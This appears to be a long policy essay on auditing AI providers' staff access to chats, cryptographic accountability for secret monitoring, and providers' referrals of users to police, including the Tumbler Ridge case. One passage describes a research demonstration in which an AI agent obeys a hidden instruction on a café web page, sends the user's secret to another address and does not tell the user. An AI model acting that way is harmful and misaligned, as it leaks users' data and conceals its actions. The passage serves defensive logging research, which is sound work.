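However, the FBI keeps no record of such refusals. The inspector general recommended that it start, and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. That is a poor argument, because without a record of refusals nobody can tell whether a new deputy director is applying the same standard as the last one or approving everything.

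### What AI providers disclose about their own staff

AI providers have said much less about how they check the people who read users' chats. When OpenAI had to preserve deleted chats for the New York Times lawsuit, it said that only "a small, audited" legal and security team could access them. It didn't explain what the auditors would check or who would see their findings. No major provider appears to publish how often its staff open users' chats, how often they break its rules by doing so, or how many employees it has disciplined.

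OpenAI and Anthropic pay for outside security audits. The best known is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. The auditors can check that the company removes access when an employee leaves, or that its systems keep logs. They don't normally check whether a reviewer had a good reason to open a particular person's chat. Companies generally share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential, so an ordinary user can't see what the auditors tested.

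The lack of published cases isn't evidence that nobody has misused access. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, is a worrying precedent, since chat histories can be at least as intimate as video. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that a Ring employee had watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women over several months in 2017. A coworker caught this after the company's systems had missed it. Ring couldn't establish how many other employees had done the same, because it had not been monitoring their access.

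Laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, mostly don't address staff who misuse their access to users' chats. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these as dangers such as loss of control over a model, harm on a catastrophic scale, or the theft of model weights that leads to injury. An employee who read an ex-partner's chats would not trigger a report. New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus. An auditor checking a developer's safety framework under such laws could find no faults in it without looking at any staff access logs.

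Privacy law in the European Union comes closer. It usually requires a company to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach of personal data, which can include an employee's unauthorized access. As with reports to the FISA court, though, the company has to discover the breach first. The rule also doesn't cover access that the company's policy permits too freely.

Google Cloud already offers customers a feature called Access Transparency, which logs when Google staff access their content and why. An AI provider could show consumers a similar log, delaying entries related to open investigations. Millions of users could then check who had accessed their data, and some would recognize suspicious entries that compliance officers would miss.

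The intelligence record suggests some details for the internal version:

- **Cover every route to the data.** Engineers should keep an inventory of every program that reads chats, including classifiers, support tools and AI agents, and compare it regularly with what the systems really do. This is the check that found the NSA's second tool.
- **Keep the logs away from the people in them.** Reviewers and their managers should not be able to edit or delete entries, and the log should include refused requests.
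- **Look for snooping separately.** Random samples can measure ordinary mistakes. To catch deliberate abuse, the provider could check all the logs for personal connections, and plant fake accounts in the names of celebrities that no employee has any reason to open.

AI providers are well placed to use machine learning in their audits. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the FBI explore machine learning to help audit its searches, but the bureau's main search system is so old that staff called it "antiquated" and struggled to modify it. An AI provider could have a model read every reason that reviewers write for opening a chat and pass the weak ones to a person. The model would make mistakes, but a false alarm would take a compliance officer a few minutes to check and wouldn't expose another user's chat unless the officer had to open it.

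Someone would still have to act on what the audit found. An audit team that reports to the head of the safety department could lose its staff as easily as the FBI's office did, and users would have no way of knowing. At a minimum, the team should report directly to the company's board, and the provider should have to announce any cut to the team's budget or authority. The team should also assess whether each kind of monitoring is still worth doing, since reviewers can open far too many chats even when the provider logs every one they open.

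## Cryptographic checks on secret monitoring

Auditors have to trust that the logs they read are complete and unedited, and the public has to trust the auditors. Cryptography can reduce how much trust both need. It lets an agency or AI provider keep its records secret while publishing evidence about them that anyone can check.

### What software can and can't replace

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama ordered a study of whether software could let intelligence agencies collect data only on their targets instead of in bulk. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection for questions about the past. If an agency learns today that someone is a terrorist, it can find out whom they called last year only if somebody kept the records.

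The council didn't try to decide whether that ability justified the loss of privacy. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had already judged the phone-records program unjustified, and the council saw no conflict between that judgment and its own conclusion.

The council defines collection as bulk if a significant portion of the data is unrelated to current targets. An AI provider's stored chats easily meet that definition. The provider also can't look back at chats it has deleted.

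The council was more hopeful about controlling how analysts use the data. It described a sealed-off database that analysts can reach only through one small program, called a guard. The guard checks each query against the rules, blocks any that break them, and logs everything in a place where analysts can't alter it. Outsiders could inspect the guard's software without seeing any intelligence.

The agencies' rules contain conflicting definitions, which someone would have to resolve before a programmer could turn the rules into code. The council also thought secrecy about the details made complete public confidence unlikely. Even people who have read the guard's software can't tell whether the agency runs that version or what the log contains.

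### Four cryptographic tools

Suppose a judge secretly allows a detective to get a suspect's email from an email company. Four tools could let the public check parts of this process while the case is still secret.

A **cryptographic commitment** works like a sealed envelope. The judge runs the order, together with a long random number, through a public formula that turns any document into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the order from the fingerprint, and the random number prevents a suspect from testing guesses at the order's wording by running them through the formula. If the judge later releases the order and the random number, anyone can run the formula again and check whether the result matches the published fingerprint. The judge can't substitute a different order, because finding one with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

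An **append-only log** is a list that people can add to but can't edit or delete from without detection. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. According to *Right to History* (2026), these logs protect billions of certificates, and a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets someone prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. The detective could prove that the email address in a hidden request matches the one in a hidden court order without revealing the address.

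**Secure multiparty computation** lets several people calculate a joint result without showing one another their figures. Say that one judge has issued seven orders and another has issued four. Each splits their number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each of three servers:

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 7 orders | 52 | −81 | 36 | 7 |
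| Judge with 4 orders | −20 | 65 | −41 | 4 |
| Sum on each server | 32 | −16 | −5 | 11 |

The servers publish only their sums, which add up to 11. A server would need the other two servers' pieces to work out either judge's number. (Real systems choose the pieces in a way that makes each one reveal nothing at all.)

### A public ledger for secret court orders

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, proposed using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to let the public check secret government records against rules that may themselves be secret. Their design also prevents officials from back-dating records. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, applied the idea to ordinary criminal investigations, included the companies that hold the data, and built and tested the main components.

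US courts often seal orders for user data and often forbid the company to tell the user. Judge Stephen Smith, who handled such orders, complained that courts then forget to unseal them. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts, and the public knows this mainly because Google chose to publish it.

In the proposed system, everyone involved posts to a public log:

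| Who posts | What they post | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order, and the date its seal expires | Whether the court later releases that same order on time |
| Investigators | A commitment to their request, and a proof that it matches an order | Whether a judge approved the request |
| Company | A commitment to the data it handed over, and a proof that this fits the order | Whether the company gave more than the order allowed |

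If a court decides not to release an order, the refusal also becomes public, as MIT News points out.

The system would make some real abuses much harder. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, before handing anything over, the company would check the judge's digital signature, which nobody can forge without the judge's secret key.

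A proof that identifies a particular court order could reveal which judge approved the surveillance and when, and a careful criminal might notice. Investigators can instead prove that their request matches one of a large group of recent orders, without revealing which one. Frankle and colleagues tested this with groups of up to 1,000 orders.

Each judge would split a figure into twelve pieces and send one to each of twelve federal appeals courts, which would calculate the totals together. The judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts is honest and its server is secure. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds once the pieces had arrived, but counting how many judges had issued more than a certain number of orders could take tens of minutes.

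Each proof was only 287 bytes long. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. The tests ran on a single computer with made-up data, so a real court system would face more practical problems, but the amount of computing required is clearly not the obstacle.

Setting up the proof system also requires secret random numbers, which must be destroyed afterward because anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and bodies from other branches of government, do the setup together, so that it is safe if even one of them is honest.

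The larger weakness is that cryptography cannot force people to record what they do. If investigators or a company leave something out, the other side may notice and tell the judge, but if the two collude, they can post nothing. Frankle and colleagues would rely on the trial judge to catch this by asking for the log entries when the evidence reaches court. They also suggest extending the system to the FISA court, but the trial judge's check would be weak there because much intelligence data never reaches a trial.

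The system therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the best-known intelligence failures. A commitment to an application is valid even if the application contains false statements. The 2009 phone-records violations are a better case for cryptography, since about nine in ten numbers on the NSA's alert list would have failed a proof that they met the court's standard. But some NSA staff believed that the standard didn't apply to the alert list, so they probably wouldn't have connected the list to the log.

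### A random sample of staff access

An AI provider could use a simpler version to back up its promises about who reads chats. At the start of each quarter, it publishes a commitment to its detection rules, including the definitions of misuse, the classifier and the score that triggers a flag. If it changes a rule, it publishes a new commitment. Whenever an employee opens a chat, the system records who opened it, when, which account it came from and the written reason, then publishes a commitment to that record. Outsiders can see the list of commitments, but not the rules or records behind them.

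After the quarter ends, an outside auditor picks records using random numbers that nobody could have predicted, such as the results of a public lottery. The provider must show the auditor those records, and any it can't or won't produce count as violations. The provider can't improve a weak reason afterwards, because the new text wouldn't match the fingerprint. It also can't pretend that a rule it wrote in March was already in force in January.

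If a share p of the records break the rules, each randomly chosen record has a chance of 1 − p of being clean. The chance that n records are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Share of records that break the rules | 300 records checked | 3,000 checked | 30,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
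| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a fraction p of the records in a log are faulty, an auditor must check about 3/p randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a provider with 100 million records needs about the same sample as one with a million. If one record in 1,000 is faulty, the sample is about 3,000 records, which would take one auditor about six weeks at five minutes each.

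These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every violation. If one record in 1,000 is a violation and the auditor checks 3,000 records but recognizes only half of the violations, the chance of catching at least one drops from 95% to 78%. An employee can also write a false but plausible reason, and the commitment only shows that nobody has changed it since.

As with the FBI's filter tool, an auditor will also miss any access that the system never logged, such as access through an old support tool. The auditor could look for such gaps by posing as a user. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a similar test for whether a provider is running the model it advertises. The provider publishes a commitment to the model. The auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer would, then reveals their identity and demands proof that the answers came from that model. An auditor of staff access could write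 chats that should trigger human review, then check that the log has a record of each chat a reviewer opened. This would test the ordinary route to the data but probably not the old support tool.

Researchers are also trying to make proofs practical for every answer a commercial service gives. The design in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) creates the proofs in the background, so users don't have to wait, and keeps the model's details and hidden instructions secret. The target is for an honest provider to fail to produce a proof for fewer than one in a million answers. A provider could perhaps use the same approach to show that a flag came from the classifier it had committed to and not from a stricter one.

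The logging that AI providers document today is more basic than cryptographic checks. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the logs that major AI services offer and the gaps in them. On Google's Vertex AI service, for example, logs of data access are off by default. OpenAI offers audit logs to customers' administrators, but its public documentation doesn't cover how detailed the logs are or how long the company keeps them.

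### Rules that depend on judgment

Sampling leaves most records unchecked, so proving that every access followed the rules would be better. A provider could do this for simple rules, such as requiring a flag before anyone opens a chat. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a hidden model reaches a certain accuracy on given test data, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains. For a misuse classifier, such a proof would be useful only if the test chats resembled real ones.

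It is much harder to prove that an employee had a good enough reason to open a chat, because that is a matter of judgment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an employer who wants to know whether a worker is medically fit to work at heights. To check the answer independently, the employer would have to ask a doctor about the worker's medical records, and asking would reveal the records.

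No zero-knowledge method can work for every check that relies on an outside source of answers, such as a doctor or a laboratory test, even if the people checking spend far longer than the original work took. The proof uses an idealized source that gives random answers, so it doesn't rule out a method for particular checks.

The problem is solved if the outside source digitally signs each answer. An independent reviewer could read the reason for each access, and the chat if necessary, and sign a decision. The provider could then prove to the public that every record in the log had a signed approval, without revealing any of them. People would still have to trust the reviewer to read carefully rather than sign whatever the provider sent. The reviewer would also have to examine every access, which could mean a million chats.

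### Chats that staff can't read

All of these checks leave evidence of what staff read, but secure hardware can stop staff from reading chats in the first place. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't inspect. Before sending a chat, the user's device requests an attestation from the processor, which is a signed statement with a fingerprint of the software running in the protected area. If the fingerprint matches a version that outside experts have examined, the device encrypts the chat so that only this software can read it.

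*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compared ways to protect a language model's computations and found that only secure hardware was practical. In theory, a provider could instead compute directly on encrypted chats, without relying on special chips.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft already has a service of this kind and that OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their own. It also cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which publishes the fingerprints of its software in a public log.

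This protection conflicts with misuse detection. A provider that can't read chats can't have people review flagged ones, and it will struggle to judge an appeal or find out why a classifier failed. One compromise is to run the classifier inside the protected area and let very little information out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests this for treaties between countries that don't trust each other. The classifier could send back only "permitted" or "not permitted".

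Private Safety Processing, the OpenAI system that shows staff only the type and severity of a suspected problem, uses a similar idea. When chats are stored on OpenAI's servers, the customer controls the encryption keys, and OpenAI says its staff have no copy. But the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so it won't help the people whose chats OpenAI's staff and contractors can already read.

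Even very short alerts can together reveal part of a user's chat. If each alert can take one of 16 values, it carries four bits, so a thousand alerts could carry 500 characters, or about a paragraph. A provider would have to design the alerts dishonestly to extract that much, but the limit on each alert wouldn't prevent it. Shiina and colleagues describe this cumulative leakage as an open issue in OpenAI's design.

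In a conference talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). Updates are difficult because each new version of a classifier has a new fingerprint, which outsiders ought to check before users' devices accept it. A provider fighting scammers may want to retrain its classifier every day, and checking that often would be hard.

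Shiina and colleagues propose letting data out when necessary, but only after the system logs exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why. The user can read the log. In their demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent obeyed, then gave the user the opening hours without mentioning what it had done. The log showed the secret in the outgoing request.

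A dishonest provider might write to one log and show users another. To prevent this, the user's device checks, before sending anything, that the AI service is tied to the same log the user will later read. Across 723 test tasks, logging added only 0.44% to the time the agent took. But users still have to trust the chip makers and whoever reviewed the software, and the system records leaks but doesn't stop them.

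If a log used for misuse detection is open to users, someone planning an attack could see that the provider had sent their chat to a reviewer. The provider could instead treat the entry as Frankle and colleagues treat a sealed court order, posting a commitment immediately and letting the user read the entry after the case closes. But even a sealed entry could warn the user, and the provider couldn't hide it under a scheme like that of Shiina and colleagues, which numbers each user's entries so that users can tell if one is missing. The provider might have to add empty sealed entries to everyone's log at random, so that a sealed entry would no longer mean the user was being investigated.

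## When AI providers pass conversations to police and governments

Once a provider gives a chat to the police, the provider's access logs and retention limits no longer control who reads it. In the United States, providers mainly disclose chats in one of three ways, each with its own legal rule.

A **referral** is the provider's own decision to report a user. Federal law generally bars companies that carry or store people's communications from giving the contents to the government, but allows it when a company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. No judge approves the disclosure. Federal law doesn't generally require it, so a provider that learns of a planned murder can usually choose not to report it.

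**Compelled disclosure** starts with a government demand. OpenAI requires a subpoena, court order or warrant before it gives US authorities a user's name, email address or payment details. For the chats themselves, it requires a warrant or equivalent, which normally means a judge has found probable cause. Officials can also ask for data in an emergency without a legal order, and OpenAI then decides whether to agree. OpenAI promises to tell users about a government demand before it complies, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. The promise doesn't cover conversations that OpenAI refers to police on its own initiative.

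A provider that learns of apparent **child sexual abuse material** on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. But the law says explicitly that providers do not have to look for the material.

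OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for the first half of 2026, which were much higher than in the previous six months:

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than content | 224 | 620 |
| For content, such as chats | 75 | 146 |
| In an emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests and 83% of content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. It doesn't explain why it disclosed no data for the other nine, which could have been weak or about accounts that didn't exist.

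OpenAI's own referrals now seem to outnumber police demands for chats, so a company, rather than a judge, usually decides to show police a chat. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, while it received an average of 73 content requests a quarter in the first half of the year. Even if those requests doubled again, referrals would still outnumber them.

Child-safety reports are far more common than either. OpenAI made 126,597 from January to June 2026, about 700 a day. WIRED put the figure for the first half of 2025 at about 75,000. OpenAI explains that one user or image can lead to several reports and that the total includes follow-up reports, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

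### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant, and five students aged 12 and 13 at the attacker's former school. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. Van Rootselaar then died by suicide.

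OpenAI had known about the account since June 2025, when its software flagged conversations about gun violence. Reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the standard for referral at the time.

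How OpenAI reached that decision is disputed. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes the province's allegation that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The lawsuit bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. O'Leary's letter mentions the review but no disagreement.

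The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed a second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then gave that account to the police.

O'Leary wrote the letter two days after Canadian ministers questioned the company. In it, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically review the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. It also said that under its newer criteria it would refer to police the account it had banned in June 2025.

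British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court in September. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also alleges the company never delivered the reforms it promised after Altman's apologies. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims in related litigation. The Canadian government has also moved to regulate chatbots, though a headline on The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* page mentions doubts about loopholes in the plan.

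It is hard to know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. In June 2025, eight months before the attack, they would have had some alarming chats, apparently with no imminent plan. They might have found weapons and removed them, or they might have visited once and closed the file. The chats would help settle this, but Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the company would not give them to the province, according to the province's attorney general.

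### The change in threshold

Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier version of OpenAI's rule, under which reviewers could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. By April 2026, OpenAI was notifying the police when chats indicated "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user had not discussed a target, a method or a time. The change from "planning" in the earlier version to "risk" matters because someone who has planned nothing can still seem risky.

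The killings probably did not originally prompt this change, since O'Leary dates the work on new criteria to "several months" before the letter and the attack happened only 16 days before it. But the killings made it very hard for OpenAI to defend a higher threshold, and they led to promises of further changes.

US intelligence agencies faced similar pressure after the attacks of September 2001. Within a month, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect some Americans' international communications without warrants, and Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress passed the Patriot Act a few weeks later. Yet the commission that investigated the attacks found serious failures in how the agencies shared and used information they already had. The CIA, for instance, knew about two of the future hijackers but didn't get the information to the right people at the FBI in time.

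Collecting more data did little to solve that problem and may have made it worse. In 2006 The New York Times reported that the NSA had sent the FBI thousands of tips a month after the attacks, and that almost all of them led to dead ends or innocent people.

Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's software flagged the account and its staff read the chats. If the company failed, it was partly by not using information it already had. More scanning would not have changed the June decision, though better detection of returning users might have given the company a second chance.

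The looser referral rule does address the decision itself, but judging the rule requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025, which OpenAI hasn't published. If there were five, OpenAI should clearly have reported them all, but the case for doing so is much less clear if there were 5,000.

### What happened after some referrals

OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The few cases that have become public vary a good deal.

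The strongest case involves a 25-year-old man in Florida. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, says that he began by telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. His messages soon turned to raping and killing his former girlfriend, and he set a deadline at the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. When officers visited the woman, they learned that he had been harassing her, and she had kept screenshots of his threats.

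He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. The plea deal gave him eight years' probation, with no prison time and no felony conviction on his record. The referral seems justified because the police found evidence outside the chats and a person in danger.

InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a BBC report, describes a less certain case, in which a Brazilian farmer spent almost two months telling ChatGPT about wanting to kill people, including his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. Police arrested the farmer on 19 June because they believed he planned to kill the boy by the next day. They found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, and said everything OpenAI had reported was confirmed.

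His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and had committed no crime. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released in August with an electronic tag, and prosecutors had not charged him by September. OpenAI linked to a report on this case as evidence that referrals work. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the police would probably have had to search the house in any event, and a noose is as consistent with planning suicide as with planning murder.

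Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relays local reporting on a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Software flagged the chat, an employee judged the threat credible, and Anthropic told the police. According to the sheriff, the woman admitted using Claude like a "diary".

She is charged with making a written threat. Florida's law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them. A paper diary kept in a drawer wouldn't qualify, and a chat may qualify only because the provider's staff can read it. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat, so a user who thought nobody was reading would have a fairly good defense.

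In both OpenAI cases, the police reportedly received what the user had typed but not what ChatGPT had replied. Without the replies, an investigator can't tell whether the user was answering a prompt in a role-play, or whether the model encouraged a violent idea. Omitting the replies may also protect the company, since they could support a lawsuit against it. A provider that refers someone should include both sides of the conversation.

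### Missed attacks and wrongful referrals

An AI provider can fail to report someone who goes on to kill, or it can send the police to someone who was venting or writing fiction. A simple formula describes the trade-off between these two mistakes.

Let p be the probability that a user will attack, and e the chance that a referral would prevent it. Let L be the harm of an attack and c the harm of reporting a harmless person. A referral does more good than harm on average if:

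p × e × L > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (c + e × L)

Suppose a wrongful referral does a thousandth as much harm as an attack, and the police would stop half of the attackers they heard about. The threshold for referral is then 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. In the earlier illustrative example, about 11,000 users were left after human review, and about one in twelve of them (about 8%) was dangerous. That is far above the threshold, so following the formula would mean referring all of them to the police, including about 10,000 harmless people.

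That conclusion assumes e stays the same, but e would fall as referrals increased, because police would have less time for each one. If police received 11,000 tips and stopped only one attacker in a hundred, the threshold would rise to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, and the same group of users would fall slightly below it.

The estimate of c may also be too low. An armed visit to a frightened or mentally ill person can end in a death, and a detention can lead to someone losing a job. People who have violent thoughts but don't want to act on them may stop discussing them with anyone. Serious mistakes happen even when identifying the clearest category of misuse. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had flagged a father's photographs of his son's infection, which a nurse had asked for. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

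A provider's incentives probably push it toward reporting too many people. If it fails to report someone who then kills people in an attack, the victims' families can sue and the company gets bad publicity. A person the police wrongly visit usually doesn't know how to challenge the referral and has little wish to publicize it. This is one reason for someone outside the company to check referrals and follow up on what happened.

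Providers can also take steps short of calling the police. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats. Pausing an account by mistake does much less harm than a mistaken police visit. But as Tumbler Ridge showed, a user can come back under another account or go elsewhere, and the provider may then know less about them than before.

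### The private-search rule

The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't bind private companies, so providers have a good deal of freedom to monitor conversations, as long as they do it for their own reasons. If a provider searches its own service and gives the police what it finds, they can generally look at the same material without a warrant.

The Supreme Court explained the limits in a 1984 case about a damaged package. FedEx employees opened it, found white powder, and called federal agents. The agents could look at what the employees had already seen, but a search that went significantly further would normally have needed a warrant.

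Whether police need a warrant can therefore depend on what a provider's reviewer has read. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered an email in which AOL's software had recognized one illegal image. NCMEC had opened the email and looked at three other attachments. The court ruled that NCMEC was acting as part of the government and had gone beyond AOL's search. In 2021 another appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. Other courts have disagreed.

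Suppose a reviewer reads 20 threatening messages, and the provider then sends the police two months of chats. The user could argue that the police needed a warrant to read the messages the reviewer had not read. The government could reply that the provider is a party to the conversation, and that anyone may show the police a letter addressed to them. EFF compares chats to emails and private letters, which would favor the user. The courts have not settled the question, but EFF's comparison seems better to me, since few people think of a chatbot as a company employee who might inform on them.

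The rule changes if the government requires the search, because a company acting for the government may count as its agent. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered drug tests that railroads gave their workers under federal rules. Some of the tests were optional for the railroads, but the Court still treated them as government searches because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. It upheld the tests because they were meant to keep trains safe. In 2001 it rejected drug tests of pregnant patients at a public hospital, where the police had helped design the program and the results could lead to arrest.

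Congress avoided most of this problem with child abuse material by requiring companies to report it but not to search for it. Appeals courts have generally accepted that a duty to report does not by itself make a company a government agent. Congress could create a similar duty for planned violence, but such plans are much harder to recognize than illegal images. If providers could be fined for failing to report but not for over-reporting, they would send the police every doubtful case. The Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police already struggled to pick out the urgent cases among the many child-safety reports they received. Companies would also have a reason not to look for planned violence if they had to report only what they knew about.

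Requiring providers to scan conversations would carry a bigger legal risk. Judges might treat every scan as a warrantless government search and exclude the resulting evidence, so a law meant to catch attackers could make some of them harder to convict. The police could still use a tip to stop an attack, which may matter more. But the government would also be ordering searches of everyone else's conversations without a judge's approval.

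Lawsuits could create some of the same pressure without a statute. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the ACLU, told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that more litigation would define when companies have a responsibility to report. She also said it is unclear whether the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts applies to chatbots. If courts made providers pay heavily for every missed attack, the companies would have little choice but to scan conversations, even without a formal order.

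### State-required monitoring in China

Chinese law requires much of what US providers do voluntarily. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI services offered to the public, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. The rules ban content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A provider can hardly comply without monitoring. Under China's wider internet rules, users generally have to register with their real identities, often through a phone number.

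Providers may run as many classifiers on an American user's chats as on a Chinese user's. The main difference is that the Chinese state decides what providers look for, including political speech, and no independent court is likely to order it to stop. US providers choose their own categories, and a defendant can ask a judge to exclude the evidence. A US law that required providers to scan for a vague category such as "extremism" would narrow that difference.

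### Section 702 orders to AI providers

The government can probably use Section 702 to obtain foreigners' chats from US AI providers. Even before 2024, the law covered companies that store or process data for the public over a network, which describes a chatbot service fairly well. Congress broadened the definition of covered companies that year, after the FISA court ruled that a certain kind of company, reportedly a data center, was not covered. The change may therefore matter less for AI providers than for businesses around them, such as those that house their servers. No public ruling applies either definition to a chatbot.

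Suppose the missile-parts broker pastes the Ohio engineer's email into ChatGPT and asks for help replying. If the NSA had targeted the broker's account, it could collect the email from OpenAI, even if the engineer had never used ChatGPT. The minimization and query rules would apply to the email as they would to any other collected message.

OpenAI's figures suggest that this was rare, at least until recently. From July to December 2025, the company received 0–249 national security requests, affecting 0–249 accounts. The law makes companies report these numbers in ranges, and the total combines FISA requests with national security letters, which the FBI can use to get limited information about a user's identity without a judge's approval. Even 249 accounts would be far fewer than the roughly 350,000 people the agencies targeted under Section 702 in 2025.

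The government's powers are less clear while the lapsed law's existing orders run out. A provider that had never received a directive could argue that the government may no longer send it one, and the government could reply that the certification still in force allows it to. Any dispute would probably take place in secret.

### Everyone who typed a given prompt

Under Section 702, the NSA has to collect messages using an identifier linked to a target, such as an email address. It can't demand every message that contains a word such as "centrifuge". Police have sometimes made broader demands. EFF describes "keyword" warrants for data on everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine, and geofence warrants for data on everyone who was near a certain place. EFF argues that such warrants often fail the Fourth Amendment's requirements of probable cause and a particular description of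 what the police will search.

The best-known keyword warrant case began with an arson attack in Denver that killed five people in 2020. Police asked Google who had searched for the house's address in the days before the fire, and this led them to three teenagers. In 2023 Colorado's supreme court let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith, but it did not approve such warrants in general.

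Forbes reported in 2025 that federal agents investigating a child abuse website had obtained a warrant for the ChatGPT account behind two prompts. A suspect had described the prompts to an undercover agent, and one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant was fairly narrow, since the agents already knew their suspect had typed those words and very few other people would have.

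If police demanded the names of everyone who had asked about a certain poison, and one in 100,000 of a billion users had done so, they would get 10,000 names to find one murderer. Most of the others would be students, worried parents and crime writers. A demand based on meaning rather than exact words would be wider still, because the provider would have to run a new classifier over everyone's stored chats. The state would then be ordering the search, so the private-search rule would not apply.

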